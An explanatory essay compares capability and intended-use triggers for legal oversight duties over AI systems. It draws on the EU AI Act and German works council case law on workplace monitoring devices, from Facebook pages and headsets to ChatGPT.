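# Capability or intended use: what should trigger oversight duties for AI systems

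## What does it mean to tie an oversight duty to capability or to intended use?

Laws that require people to oversee AI systems have to state which systems they cover. Legislators mainly define coverage by capability, meaning what a system is able to do, or by intended use, meaning what somebody wants it for. Labour law, export control, medical device law and the AI Act of 2024, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, all use one approach or the other, and often a mixture. Who has to act, when they have to act, and which systems the law does not cover all depend on that choice.

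Suppose a firm buys software to transcribe its meetings. Management wants minutes and does not intend to monitor anyone, but the transcript records who said what, and a manager can search it a year later. Does the firm owe its staff anything before it switches the software on, such as a notice, a negotiation or an independent check?

German employers already face this question with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which can write the minutes of a video meeting. Before employers talk to staff representatives, the law firm CMS advises them in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* to establish what monitoring of behaviour and performance the software makes possible and what monitoring they want to carry out. The meeting software makes a good deal of monitoring possible, but the employers want to carry out none.

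### Duties and triggers

An oversight duty is a legal obligation to have people check, negotiate, license, evaluate, report or supervise a system. Its trigger is the fact that brings a system or an actor under the duty. Legislators can set the duty and its trigger separately, so a heavy duty can have a wide trigger. In Germany, for example, an employer who introduces software able to monitor staff needs the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents employees, or a ruling that replaces that agreement. The AI Act gives employers a lighter duty with a narrower trigger. They only have to inform workers and their representatives, and only if the system counts as "high-risk", which depends mainly on its intended use.

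Four kinds of trigger recur in the law:

- A *capability trigger* applies as soon as a system is able to do something, whatever anyone intends. German courts read the country's workplace monitoring rule in this way.
- An *intended-purpose trigger* applies when a listed use is what the system is for, which authorities normally judge by what its provider has stated. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems intended for selecting job applicants.
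- An *actual-use trigger* applies only once somebody puts the system to the listed use. UK data protection law, as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), restricts "significant decisions" based solely on automated processing.
- A *proxy threshold* is a measurable quantity that stands in for capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one able to perform many distinct tasks and to serve as the base for many systems, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

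Each trigger treats the meeting software differently. A capability trigger applies as soon as the firm introduces it. An intended-purpose trigger probably does not. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when one strays from its route. The Commission treats any monitoring of workers there as "incidental" and leaves the system outside the high-risk category. A provider that sells its software for taking minutes could expect similar treatment. An actual-use trigger would not apply until, for example, a manager relied on the transcripts in an appraisal. The compute threshold concerns only the developer of the underlying model and depends on the number of operations used in training, regardless of how the model is used in meetings.

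The triggers also differ in timing. A duty that depends on capability or intended purpose can arise before anyone uses the system, so somebody can check it first, but a duty that depends on actual use can arise only once use begins. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for prohibitions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, where a ban on a capability implies testing in advance and a ban on a use implies policing conduct. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". They did not choose the sample to be representative, and it leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the strongest models. It still shows how unusual capability rules are among governments regulating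 AI outside those two countries.

### Whose intention counts

"Intended use" has no definite meaning until the law specifies whose intention it refers to, because people can have different plans for the same software. For example, the provider, which places the software on the market under its own name, may sell it for taking minutes. The deployer, the firm that uses it in its work, may also want minutes, while a team leader who uses it every day wants to find out who contributes least.

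Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is first of all the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An intended-use test can also be based on what the deployer intends, but the EU starts with the provider. One reason is that when the provider has to assess the intended use, there may be no deployer whose plans anyone could examine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text put out for consultation in May 2026, states that the provider must make this assessment before the system goes on the market.

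A deployer that changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market, so that the system becomes high-risk, may take on the provider's obligations. The firm with the meeting software would run that risk if it decided to use its transcripts to rate staff.

American medical device law divides responsibility in a comparable way. The federal rule *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) bases intended use on the intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. A distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labelling for that use. Doctors often use devices for unapproved purposes, but a maker's knowledge of such a use does not by itself show that the maker intends it.

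There is a case for giving the deployer's intention more weight. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe that deployers and providers of finished systems understand the setting and downstream uses better than the developers of the underlying models, who have more technical expertise. But if the trigger depended on the deployer's intention alone, identical software would be subject to a duty in some offices and not others, and a new head of personnel could change its status.

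### Private intention and inferred intention

A duty tied to intended use also depends on how anyone can prove intention. Outsiders cannot see what a firm's managers privately intend, and the firm that would bear the duty holds most of the evidence. If the managers' sincere wishes settled the matter, the inquiry would end once they said they did not want to monitor anyone.

Product regulators avoid this by inferring intention from outward facts. The American device rule lets an authority establish "objective intent" from what the responsible persons say, from "the design or composition of the article", or from the circumstances of its distribution. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), describes the fairly recent addition of design and composition to the regulatory definition as an expansion. It also lists other evidence that can bear on intended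 use, including internal company documents, a product's "well-known uses and abuses", and claims that the manufacturer never made in public.

An intended-use test moves closer to a capability test as authorities rely more on a product's design and less on evidence of what the company wants, such as a sales brochure. The design is evidence of what the product can do, so an authority that infers purpose from it is using capability as proof.

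The same shift is visible in the EU. Gardhouse and her co-authors describe it as unsettled whether a provider can keep an AI agent (a system that pursues goals through its own sequence of actions) out of the high-risk category simply by describing its use in other terms. The European Commission's draft guidelines give a partial answer. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes the excluded use. This is the Commission's view, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

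Inferred intention and capability still differ in one important respect. Under the draft guidelines, a provider whose system could serve a high-risk use can keep it outside the high-risk category by limiting that use clearly and coherently in all its materials. Under a capability trigger, changing the wording does not help, and the provider or the deployer has to remove the ability itself.

### What "able to" means

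Whether software can do something depends on what one is allowed to change before testing it. The answer is therefore not a simple yes or no, although that apparent simplicity makes capability look more definite than intended use.

Suppose the meeting software arrives with speaker names switched off. *As delivered and configured*, it cannot show who said what. *After a change of setting*, it can, because an administrator can tick a box to make the names appear. *After modification or with added tools*, it can do things the provider never built. For example, the firm's IT department could pass the transcripts to a language model and have it score every employee's contributions.

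A rule that counts only what a product can do as delivered is easy to apply, but a vendor can easily evade it by shipping the product with the sensitive function turned off. A rule that counts everything the product could do after modification covers too much. It would treat a plain audio recorder as a device for rating staff because the recorder could be connected to a language model, and it would treat almost anything else that stores data about people at work the same way.

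Settings are awkward because they are easy to change and a system's classification can depend on them. Under the European Commission's draft, software that watches for workers' mistakes, such as sending a document to the wrong recipient, would not be high-risk if it alerts only the worker and was not designed to push for more output. That assurance no longer holds if the alert also goes to the employer, which in many products would take one change in a configuration menu.

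With AI, it can also be hard to say whether the model or the system has the ability. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, the model inside the meeting software may be able to judge a speaker's tone even if the system offers no way to ask for it. A Chinese court dealt with this distinction in a case over AlienChat, a chat application. It convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and did not place the fault with the underlying model, because components the developers had built around it elicited the output. Many legal texts do not make the distinction clear. Of the 52 definitions of general-purpose AI and its subtypes that Schwab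 and colleagues collected, half describe a model, four describe a system in the AI Act's sense, and most of the others do not specify which they mean.

For the most capable models, the EU has moved towards the widest sense of "able to". Gardhouse and colleagues explain that its voluntary code of practice commits developers to evaluations that draw out what a model can do in practice, including with tools or scaffolding (surrounding software that lets it work through a task in steps). They note that such testing is limited because a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone else has placed the model in a particular set-up. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems also covers combinations, but based on their purpose. It would treat linked systems as one if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor could not escape the high-risk rules by splitting a rating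 tool into modules that each look harmless.

### Covering too much and covering too little

Any trigger will make errors in some cases. It over-includes when it covers cases that do not carry the risk the rule is aimed at, and under-includes when it misses cases that do. If the aim is to prevent the surveillance of staff, a capability trigger over-includes when it forces a negotiation over transcripts that nobody will ever search. An intended-purpose trigger under-includes when a firm buys the software to take meeting minutes and later uses the transcripts for appraisals. Which cases count as errors depends on the law's aim. If the law is also meant to spare employees the pressure of knowing that a searchable record exists, covering the unread transcripts is not an error.

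*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for a legal definition of scope. The definition must avoid over-inclusion, a requirement Schuett derives from the principle of proportionality, and under-inclusion, which would make the law ineffective. It must be precise and understandable, so that people can tell what the law requires of them. It should also be practicable, meaning that someone with ordinary information can apply it with little effort, and flexible enough to outlast technical change.

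The term "artificial intelligence" does badly by these standards. It covers game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some definitions require a system to achieve its goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure is what makes it dangerous. Schuett therefore recommends that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and define scope by what causes it: the technical approach ("how it is made"), the application ("what it is used for") or the capability ("what it can do"). The table shows whether Schuett thinks each kind of definition meets the six requirements.

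| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids over-inclusion | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids under-inclusion | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Application is the only basis for an oversight duty that avoids over-inclusion, because a legislator can name the harmful use directly. A duty based on capability covers too much. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is much of a hazard. Capability is the more flexible basis, because new applications keep appearing and a list of uses becomes outdated.

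The "yes" for the precision of capability definitions is the verdict most open to doubt, because it rests on abilities that are either present or absent, such as physical movement. The meeting software example showed that even a simple ability can soon depend on settings and attachments. Schuett similarly expects any legal definition of general intelligence to be highly vague, and suggests naming narrower abilities instead, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly. The wording of a rule can also change which category it belongs to. Schuett counts making decisions with legal effect as a capability and cites Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an existing example. But Article 22 has an actual-use trigger, because it protects people from decisions that somebody actually takes by automated means.

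Schuett prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This reduces over-inclusion, but each condition joined by "and" also excludes more systems. Conditions joined by "or" have the reverse effect. In a later version of the paper, Schuett suggested that the Commission narrow its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which combined a list of techniques with a list of applications, by adding capabilities. EU legislators did include capability in the final Act, but as a separate trigger, so developers of general-purpose models have their own duties whatever the intended application.

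## How did German courts turn "intended to monitor" into "able to monitor"?

German judges derived a capability trigger in labour law from a statute that refers to purpose, whereas EU legislators wrote one into the AI Act. The statute, the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*, or BetrVG), sets out the rights of works councils. Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the councils a say, known as co-determination, over the introduction and use of devices that "dazu bestimmt sind, das Verhalten oder die Leistung der Arbeitnehmer zu überwachen" ("are intended to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees").

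Works councils rely on this provision for much of their say over new technology. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the Act has no equally explicit rule for other uses of digital technology. If employers could avoid the provision by showing that they did not intend to monitor anyone, they could install a lot of software without negotiating.

### The employer's aim or the device's abilities

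*Digitale Klausurenwerkstatt Arbeitsrecht* (Malorny, Rech and Daum, 2025), a collection of practice cases for law students, uses an invented company to compare two readings of *bestimmt* ("intended"). The company plans to give its staff Microsoft 365, whose office programs record how people work, for example what time someone edited a document. As administrator, the company can view these records and link them to individuals, but management only wants to update its IT and has no interest in checking anyone's performance.

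On the *subjective* reading, a device is intended to monitor only if the employer uses it for that purpose, so the company could install the office programs without asking the works council. On the *objective* reading, known as the test of objective suitability, it is enough that the device records or evaluates employees' behaviour and so lets the employer check on them. The office programs do this, so the works council has a say.

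The package also contains an analytics module that calculates how long teams of five take to complete their tasks. Both readings cover the module because the company would use it to analyse performance. The readings differ only on technology that an employer could use for monitoring but acquired for another reason, which includes much ordinary office software.

The wording gives some support to the subjective reading. "Intended" normally implies a person who intends something, and the explanatory notes to the 1971 bill refer to devices that "have the purpose" of monitoring employees. The person who introduces a device usually decides its purpose.

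Malorny and her co-authors reply that neither the Act nor the notes specify from whose point of view a court should judge a device's purpose. A neutral observer might regard a device as intended for monitoring even if its owner never uses it that way. This is convincing for a time clock or a camera above a till, but less so for a word processor, which a neutral observer would say is intended for writing. The reply therefore shows that a court may look past the employer's own aim to the device's apparent purpose, but not that the mere ability to monitor is enough.

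Another argument for the objective reading relies on the rule's purpose. Legislators adopted the rule to protect employees' right of personality, which in German law includes deciding for oneself when and how much to disclose about one's life. On this view, an employer intrudes on that right by collecting data about an employee's behaviour, even if no one plans to evaluate it.

Intention is also hard to prove, so an employer could avoid co-determination by denying that it intended to monitor. But that does not by itself require a capability test, because a court could infer intention from outward facts, as American device regulators do.

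The subjective reading is harder to apply when an employer changes its mind later. Suppose the company installs the office programs without intending to monitor anyone, and two years later a new manager starts checking the logs. The works council had no say at the start. To give it a say now, a court would have to treat the manager's plan as a new introduction of software the whole staff already uses. The council would also have to keep checking whether management's intentions had changed, and by the time it found out, the company would already hold two years of records.

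### From the 1975 decision to personnel databases

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) adopted the objective reading on 9 September 1975 (1 ABR 20/74, published in the court's collected rulings as BAGE 27, 256) and has kept to it ever since. Malorny and her co-authors trace two of the arguments above to that decision: that collecting data about behaviour is already an intrusion, and that the wording leaves the point of view open.

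On 14 September 1984 (1 ABR 23/82), the labour court ruled on data processing. The Federal Constitutional Court had recently recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people can in principle decide who may use their personal data. The German government later told the Bundestag that the labour court had drawn significant consequences for co-determination from the constitutional court's judgment. It described the 1984 decision as pointing the way for personnel information systems, the databases employers use to store and analyse information about their staff.

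The Bundesarbeitsgericht treats both collecting information about employees and evaluating information that already exists as monitoring. It repeated this settled view in *1 ABN 36/18* (2018). Software, such as a database, can therefore come under the provision even if, unlike a camera, it gathers no new information and only sorts facts the employer already had.

### Complaints on a Facebook page

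The test's most surprising result came in a case about public relations. In April 2013, a group of blood donation services with about 1,300 employees opened a Facebook page where visitors could publish posts. One visitor complained about how an employee had inserted the needle. Another accused a doctor of failing to examine a donor properly before taking blood, after which the donor nearly collapsed.

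The works council for the corporate group wanted the employer to delete the page, or at least to stop visitors posting until the council agreed. The employer admitted that it might learn about poor work from a post, but argued that it was not collecting this information, because the public supplied it without being asked and the company did not analyse it.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht, in *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), rejected that defence. A post could identify an employee by name or through the circumstances it described. This was realistic because each donation session had one or more doctors and only three to seven other staff. The court had accepted since 1985 that a system can monitor people by processing data entered by hand, so it did not matter that visitors typed in the information. It was enough that the employer could judge an employee's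 work by combining a post with other information.

The court considered it irrelevant that the page was not designed to monitor employees and that the employer had not invited comments about them. It also did not matter whether the employer wanted to process the posts or respond to them, because gathering information about employees already counts as monitoring.

This ruling went well beyond the idea of a neutral observer, since few observers would say that a page advertising blood donation is intended to monitor nurses. The decision makes sense only if "intended" means "able to". That reading has to be justified by the protection of employees, because the word's ordinary meaning does not support it.

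Some German scholars criticised the decision. In a doctoral thesis on monitoring and data protection, *Implementierung elektronischer Überwachungseinrichtungen durch Betriebsvereinbarungen vor dem Hintergrund der DSGVO*, Köllmann (2021) considers that criticism unjustified. Köllmann also does not think new technology makes it necessary to reform the provision.

The court refused the works council's request to have the page deleted, because the page's fixed functions, such as visitor statistics, did not allow the employer to monitor individual employees. Only the visitor posts were subject to co-determination, and the employer could switch them off in the page's settings.

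### An attendance list in Excel

Two years later, an employer that had replaced handwritten attendance records with a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet asked the court to exempt trivial cases. The works council had gone to court to stop the employer from making certain coded entries without the council's agreement, and had mostly won in two lower courts. The regional court refused leave to appeal, and the employer challenged that refusal. To succeed, it had to show, among other things, that the case raised a legal question that still needed an answer.

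The employer questioned whether everyday standard software counts as "intended" to monitor when it merely makes simple addition easier or offers functions for an evaluation that somebody could also do by hand. It suggested that the software should at least have to meet a threshold of significance.

This objection was reasonable. A manager can count absences on a paper list, and a spreadsheet only makes the counting faster. If the law does not give the works council this right over the paper list, it is not obvious why it should for the same list on a screen.

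The Bundesarbeitsgericht nevertheless found the answer too clear to merit an appeal. In 2012 it had already applied the provision to the use of SAP, a large business software package, for personnel administration. It saw no reason to treat Excel differently, noting that SAP is also a standard product. A threshold based on how significant or common a program is would not fit the rule's purpose. Once an employer manages its personnel data digitally, it can process the data further to monitor staff, whichever program it uses.

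This last point is the court's best answer to the comparison with paper. The risk comes from what an employer can do with the data once they are entered, such as sorting them, linking them to other records or comparing employees. That risk changes little if the first calculation is simple.

The ruling can be overstated. The employer was already using the spreadsheet to record when its employees were present, and the court's definition refers to systems that collect and record data about identifiable people. The court held that software already holding such data is not exempt just because the software is ordinary or the monitoring slight. It did not have to decide whether an employer needs the works council's agreement to install Excel before any such data is entered.

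### The headset ruling of 2024

In the spreadsheet and Facebook cases, the employer's system stored information that a manager could look up later. The court went further on 16 July 2024, in a case about headsets that stored no speech.

A clothing retailer with a parent company in Dublin introduced headsets across its German shops so that staff could talk to one another. One shop employed more than 200 people and was due to have about 34 headsets. Managers and supervisors had to wear them, as did some staff at the tills, in the fitting rooms and on the tidying and returns team. Other employees could choose whether to use one.

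Several features of the system seemed to protect the staff. Employees took a headset at random from a shared pool each day, and nobody recorded who had used which one. The system could not record sound and did not transmit conversations to other shops. However, the employer used only one mode, in which all the headsets in a shop formed a single group, so anyone wearing one could hear what everyone else said into theirs.

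The manufacturer also provided an online portal that showed which headsets were connected and when. IT staff in Dublin used it to look after the system for the whole company.

The shop's works council asked the courts to prohibit the headsets until the council agreed to them or a conciliation board's decision replaced its agreement. Two lower courts dismissed the claim, and the council appealed to the Bundesarbeitsgericht (*1 ABR 16/23*, 2024).

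The judges first decided that the portal did not make the system a monitoring device, because nobody could connect its data to individual employees. A manager might see which headset somebody picked up and learn its identification number, but the court dismissed that possibility as theoretical.

Managers in the shop could, however, listen to the other headset users' live conversations at any time, which gave them access to far more of what their staff said at work than they would have had without the system. The employer itself had stated that managers could always follow the behaviour of everyone on a shift who wore a headset. Although staff shared the headsets, a manager could still identify a speaker by recognising their voice, hearing somebody use their name, or working out who it was from the conversation and the duty roster.

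The employer objected that the system did not record anything. The court replied that monitoring does not require a recording, and that it is enough for a technical device to carry out part of the process. The headsets picked up and transmitted speech, and a manager could complete the monitoring by listening. The court compared this to an earlier case about video images that nobody stored.

The court had slightly changed its definition to allow for this. In the Facebook ruling, the Bundesarbeitsgericht had written that a device must document information so that it remains available for at least some time. The judges in the headset case left out that requirement and described a suitable device as one that can collect "and/or" record information about behaviour or performance, where the earlier ruling had only "and". The change matters for any technology that analyses or relays what employees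 do without keeping a copy.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht repeated that a device is "intended" to monitor if it is objectively suitable for doing so, so the employer's reason for buying the headsets made no difference. The company may well have wanted only to help its staff coordinate their work, but every manager with a headset could hear them. A shop assistant could not know whether a manager was listening for a request from the fitting rooms or for signs of idleness.

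Even so, the works council lost. German companies with several establishments can have a works council in each one and a company-wide council above them. The local council normally exercises the right of co-determination. The company-wide council is responsible only if a matter affects more than one establishment and there is a compelling need for uniform rules. Neither the employer's wish for uniformity nor a saving in costs is enough.

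The court found such a need here because the IT staff in Dublin maintained the headsets for all the shops through the portal, and the local shop had no IT department. The council argued that conversations never left the shop, so any monitoring was a local matter. But the court regarded the headsets, software and portal as one technical device, and it would not divide responsibility for that device between two councils. The portal therefore helped determine which council had the right to negotiate, although it had not been enough to establish that the system could monitor anyone.

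The company-wide council had already used that right, signing a general agreement on IT systems with the employer in 2018 and a specific one on the headsets in 2021. The local council's claim would have failed whether or not the headsets counted as monitoring devices, so the court did not need to decide that point. It did so anyway, at length, and put the conclusion in the official headnote, a clear signal to other employers.

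### Why exposure to monitoring is enough

The Bundesarbeitsgericht's reasoning depends on the view that technical monitoring affects people even if nobody ever acts on the results. In the headset ruling, it explained that employees often cannot perceive how a technical system gathers data about them and usually cannot escape it. Being part of a system they cannot influence can make them more dependent on the employer and restrict the free development of their personality. The court had used the same reasoning in *1 ABR 43/12*, a December 2013 case about using Google Maps for accounting purposes, although the works council lost.

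Employees can see a supervisor coming and know when the supervisor has gone, but with a technical system they may have to assume that somebody could be checking on them at any moment. The court calls this "monitoring pressure" (*Überwachungsdruck*). The blood donation staff were under such pressure because visitors could at any time post complaints about them that the employer and an unlimited number of strangers could read.

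The two parts of the explanation do not apply equally well to every case. The shop staff wore the headsets and could hear their colleagues, so they could perceive the system, but they could not tell whether a manager was paying attention to them. The lack of an escape therefore matters more in that ruling. An employee could take off the headset or turn the volume down to zero, but the court pointed out that a manager might conclude from the silence that the person was not working properly.

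The judges inferred the pressure from how the system worked and did not rely on evidence about how the staff felt. That is a normal way to decide whether somebody's rights are at stake, but the ruling is not evidence that headsets make shop assistants anxious or change how they work, or that people care much about data nobody looks at.

If one accepts the court's view of the harm, however, the employer's intention is irrelevant. Two employees with identical headsets and equally attentive managers are equally exposed to that harm, even if one company bought the system for monitoring and the other for convenience. A test based on intention would protect only the employee whose company bought it for monitoring.

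### What the employer has to do

Objective suitability determines only whether the works council has a say, not whether the employer may use the technology. An employer whose new software counts as "intended to monitor" has to negotiate with the works council, usually about how to use the software and what to do with the data.

The duty begins when an employer "introduces" a device in the sense of the Act. According to Malorny and colleagues, this happens once the employer has firmly decided to acquire the device, which can be well before anyone switches it on. The right also covers the device's use, which begins when the device goes into operation and starts processing data about behaviour.

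In the Facebook case, the employer and the works council disagreed about whether the employer should publish visitors' comments on its staff's work, and what criteria it should use to select them. The employer could have set the page to hold every post for approval, but that would not have satisfied the council, which wanted a say in the approval rules. In the headset case, the council repeatedly said that it did not object to introducing the headsets and was concerned with how the shop would use them.

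Employers and works councils usually record the outcome in a works agreement, a contract that applies to the whole establishment or company. Köllmann discusses possible terms, including rules on who may access the data, when the employer may analyse them and when it must delete them. An agreement can also set penalties, or prevent the employer from using improperly obtained data as evidence against an employee. Such terms can reduce the risk of monitoring while keeping the software's useful functions.

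If negotiations fail, either side can turn to a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*). The employer and the works council appoint equal numbers of members, and an impartial person chairs it. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, so the works council cannot block a system indefinitely by refusing to agree, and the employer cannot impose its own terms by outwaiting the council.

An employer who goes ahead without an agreement or a decision by the board risks an injunction. The Act itself provides for one only if the employer grossly breaches its duties. Malorny and her co-authors explain that an employer does not commit a gross breach by acting on a defensible view of a difficult and unsettled legal question. The law on new technology is often unsettled, so that provision alone would have given works councils little protection when they needed it most.

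In 1983 the Federal Labour Court rejected any wider right to an injunction. It later changed its position, reasoning that employers and works councils have a duty to cooperate in good faith. Co-determination would have little effect if a works council could not stop an employer from ignoring it. In the Facebook ruling, the court confirmed that the council does not have to prove a gross breach. An injunction requires a risk that the employer will repeat the violation, but the courts presume this risk once a violation has occurred.

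The resulting order lasts only until the employer has followed the procedure. The court prohibited the blood donation group from allowing visitor posts on its page "as long as" it had neither the council's consent nor a decision by the conciliation board. The rest of the page could stay online.

A works agreement does not make every kind of monitoring lawful. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht examined rules, in the form of a works agreement, for a "workload statistic" that would have recorded, stored and evaluated employees' individual work steps throughout their working time. The court classed this as a serious intrusion on their right of personality.

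## Where does the German test stop, and how does it treat AI tools?

If courts took objective suitability literally, the test would cover almost any tool. A manager can check on an employee with a telephone, a wall clock or an internet search, and nobody expects an employer to negotiate over each of them. The Bundesarbeitsgericht has therefore attached conditions to the test. They matter especially for AI tools, because a language model can do so many things that the result depends on which of them count.

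### A route planner and an expense claim

In June 2009, an employee of a logistics company in the Deutsche Post DHL group claimed travel expenses for attending a staff meeting. The branch manager thought the stated distance was too long and looked up the route from the employee's home on Google Maps. The company told the employee about the discrepancy and later issued a formal warning. Its works council then asked the courts to stop the company from using Google Maps this way until the two sides had agreed on it, with a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach.

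The Bundesarbeitsgericht dismissed the claim on 10 December 2013 (1 ABR 43/12), as two lower courts had done. It repeated that the employer's intention is irrelevant, but relied on another part of its definition, which requires the device itself to do at least the core of the monitoring by automatically processing data about particular events. A person can do the rest.

Google Maps suggests routes and estimates distances and driving times. Unlike a GPS tracker, which records a journey as it happens, it did not show which way the employee had driven. The court also stressed that a member of staff decided whether to open the route planner, what to make of the result and whether to take the matter further. A discrepancy did not automatically lead to any measure against the employee. Any pressure to take the shortest route came from the company's reimbursement rules, not from the program.

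The emphasis on human decisions is hard to reconcile with the court's other rulings. A manager who searches a personnel database also decides when to look and what to do about the result, yet the court has treated such databases as monitoring devices since the 1980s. The better explanation is that a personnel database holds information about employees, while a route planner only has information about roads. The manager, not the route planner, compared the route with the expense claim.

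Another passage fits poorly with the objective test. The lower courts had not established whether the company used Google Maps to test its employees' honesty or only to calculate the shortest route, which was all it reimbursed. If it only calculated the route, the Bundesarbeitsgericht wrote, the program was not "intended" to monitor. That looks like an actual-use trigger, since the program and the addresses are the same in both cases. One possible explanation is that an employer who only calculates the shortest route does not need the employee's own figure, so it learns nothing about the employee's conduct. The court did not have to decide how the company had used the program, because the works council would have lost either way.

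A chatbot could fall on either side of this line. If a manager asks it how long a routine report should take and then compares the answer with an employee's timesheet, the chatbot has done no more than the route planner did. If the manager instead pastes in the employee's emails and asks for an assessment of their tone, the software itself evaluates behaviour. The court has treated such evaluation as monitoring since 1984, and it still counts if a person enters the data by hand. An AI agent that searched the employee's mailbox unprompted and reported problems would need even less input from the manager.

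The model could be identical in all these examples. They differ in what information about employees the employer lets it process, so a court cannot apply the test by looking at the model alone.

### Data that nobody can trace to a person

Two further limits come from the 2024 headset ruling, where the Bundesarbeitsgericht explained why the connection data in the manufacturer's online portal did not make the system a monitoring device.

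Monitoring normally requires data that the employer can trace to individual employees. The court makes an exception when a device measures a group's performance and the resulting pressure reaches each member. It applied this exception in 1994 to six to eight employees on group piecework, where pay depends on the group's joint output. A slow worker in such a group lowers the others' pay, so a figure for the whole group can put pressure on that person. The shop staff with headsets were neither a comparably small group nor tied to one another in this way.

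The court also refused to count a theoretical possibility of identifying somebody, such as a manager happening to learn a headset's number. The lower courts had not established whether the portal could label each headset with an employee's name, but the judges considered this irrelevant. Nobody recorded who had which headset, so the employer would not have known what name to enter.

This makes the German test narrower than the phrase "able to monitor" suggests. The court asked what the employer could find out given how the shop handed out its headsets, not what the portal could show under some other arrangement. An employer can therefore keep a product outside the provision by organising work so that the data stay anonymous. But the arrangement can easily change. If a supervisor started writing down who took which headset, the same portal would show when each employee was connected, and the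 works council might not hear about it.

It is less clear how likely an employee's identification has to be. A manager who knows the staff can recognise a voice without effort, but would need luck to learn a headset's number. Many cases fall in between. For example, a firm might receive its employees' chatbot prompts with the names removed but the times and topics left in. Matching them to individuals by hand would be tedious, but a language model with access to the staff calendar could do it in minutes, so it would be difficult to call the possibility of identification theoretical.

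### How administrative courts treat the parallel rule

Public employees in Germany elect staff councils (*Personalräte*) instead of works councils. Separate federal and state laws govern them, and administrative courts decide their disputes. The federal law's provision on monitoring devices uses almost the same words as the one in the Works Constitution Act, and the Federal Administrative Court also reads it as a test of objective suitability.

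In May 2023 that court ruled on a case very similar to the one about the blood donation service's Facebook page. The federal pension insurer ran pages on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter where visitors could post comments, some of which might concern its employees. The court agreed that storing such comments can amount to monitoring. But nobody can know in advance whether visitors will write about individual employees, so the court required a sufficient probability that they would, judged objectively from the circumstances. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine whether that probability existed.

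The labour court also noted that donors could realistically identify staff, but it did not require the kind of forecast that applies to staff councils. Requiring a forecast makes the test less likely to cover cases it shouldn't. For example, an office that only posts changes to its opening hours is less likely to attract remarks about named officials than one that introduces its staff in short films. But the requirement also gives the two sides something else to disagree about, and there may be no comments to judge from at the time of the decision.

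### ChatGPT in a private account

The Hamburg Labour Court (Arbeitsgericht Hamburg) applied the provision to generative AI on 16 January 2024 (24 BVGa 1/24). *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, describes the decision as the first on how some co-determination rights apply to ChatGPT.

The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, wanted its staff to try generative AI as a new tool and published guidelines and a manual on its intranet. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), employees could use AI at work voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. The works council applied for a temporary injunction banning the use of ChatGPT and other AI and requiring the employer to remove the information from the intranet.

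The court rejected the application. The employer had no access to the employees' private ChatGPT accounts, although ChatGPT can store what people type into it and those records would reveal a good deal about how they work. The law firm Bird & Bird reports that the court saw no risk of monitoring pressure, because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses that the employer had not provided any AI infrastructure of its own.

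The browser, which ran on the company's computers, also recorded the pages users visited. That did not help the works council either, because the council's side had already exercised its right through a group-wide agreement on browser use.

Under the decision, a device must be able to monitor *for the employer*, a condition that the wording of the objective test leaves out. A technology company that records everything an employee does may raise serious data protection questions, but the employee is not under pressure from the employer if the employer cannot see the records.

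The works council had also relied on section 87(1) no. 1, which concerns order and conduct in the establishment, and no. 7, which concerns health protection. Both arguments failed, as the legal blog Employment Law Worldview explains. Labour courts apply no. 1 to rules on how people behave towards one another at work, but not to instructions on how to do the work itself. The guidelines on ChatGPT were instructions on how to do the work, so no. 1 did not apply.

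Other employers cannot infer much from this result. A first-instance court reached it in interim proceedings, and the arrangement was unusual, since few employers want to rely on staff to pay for their own tools. Private accounts also leave a company with little control over what its staff disclose. In a briefing for employers, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) strongly recommends rules on employees' use of AI, partly because allowing such use can create copyright risks.

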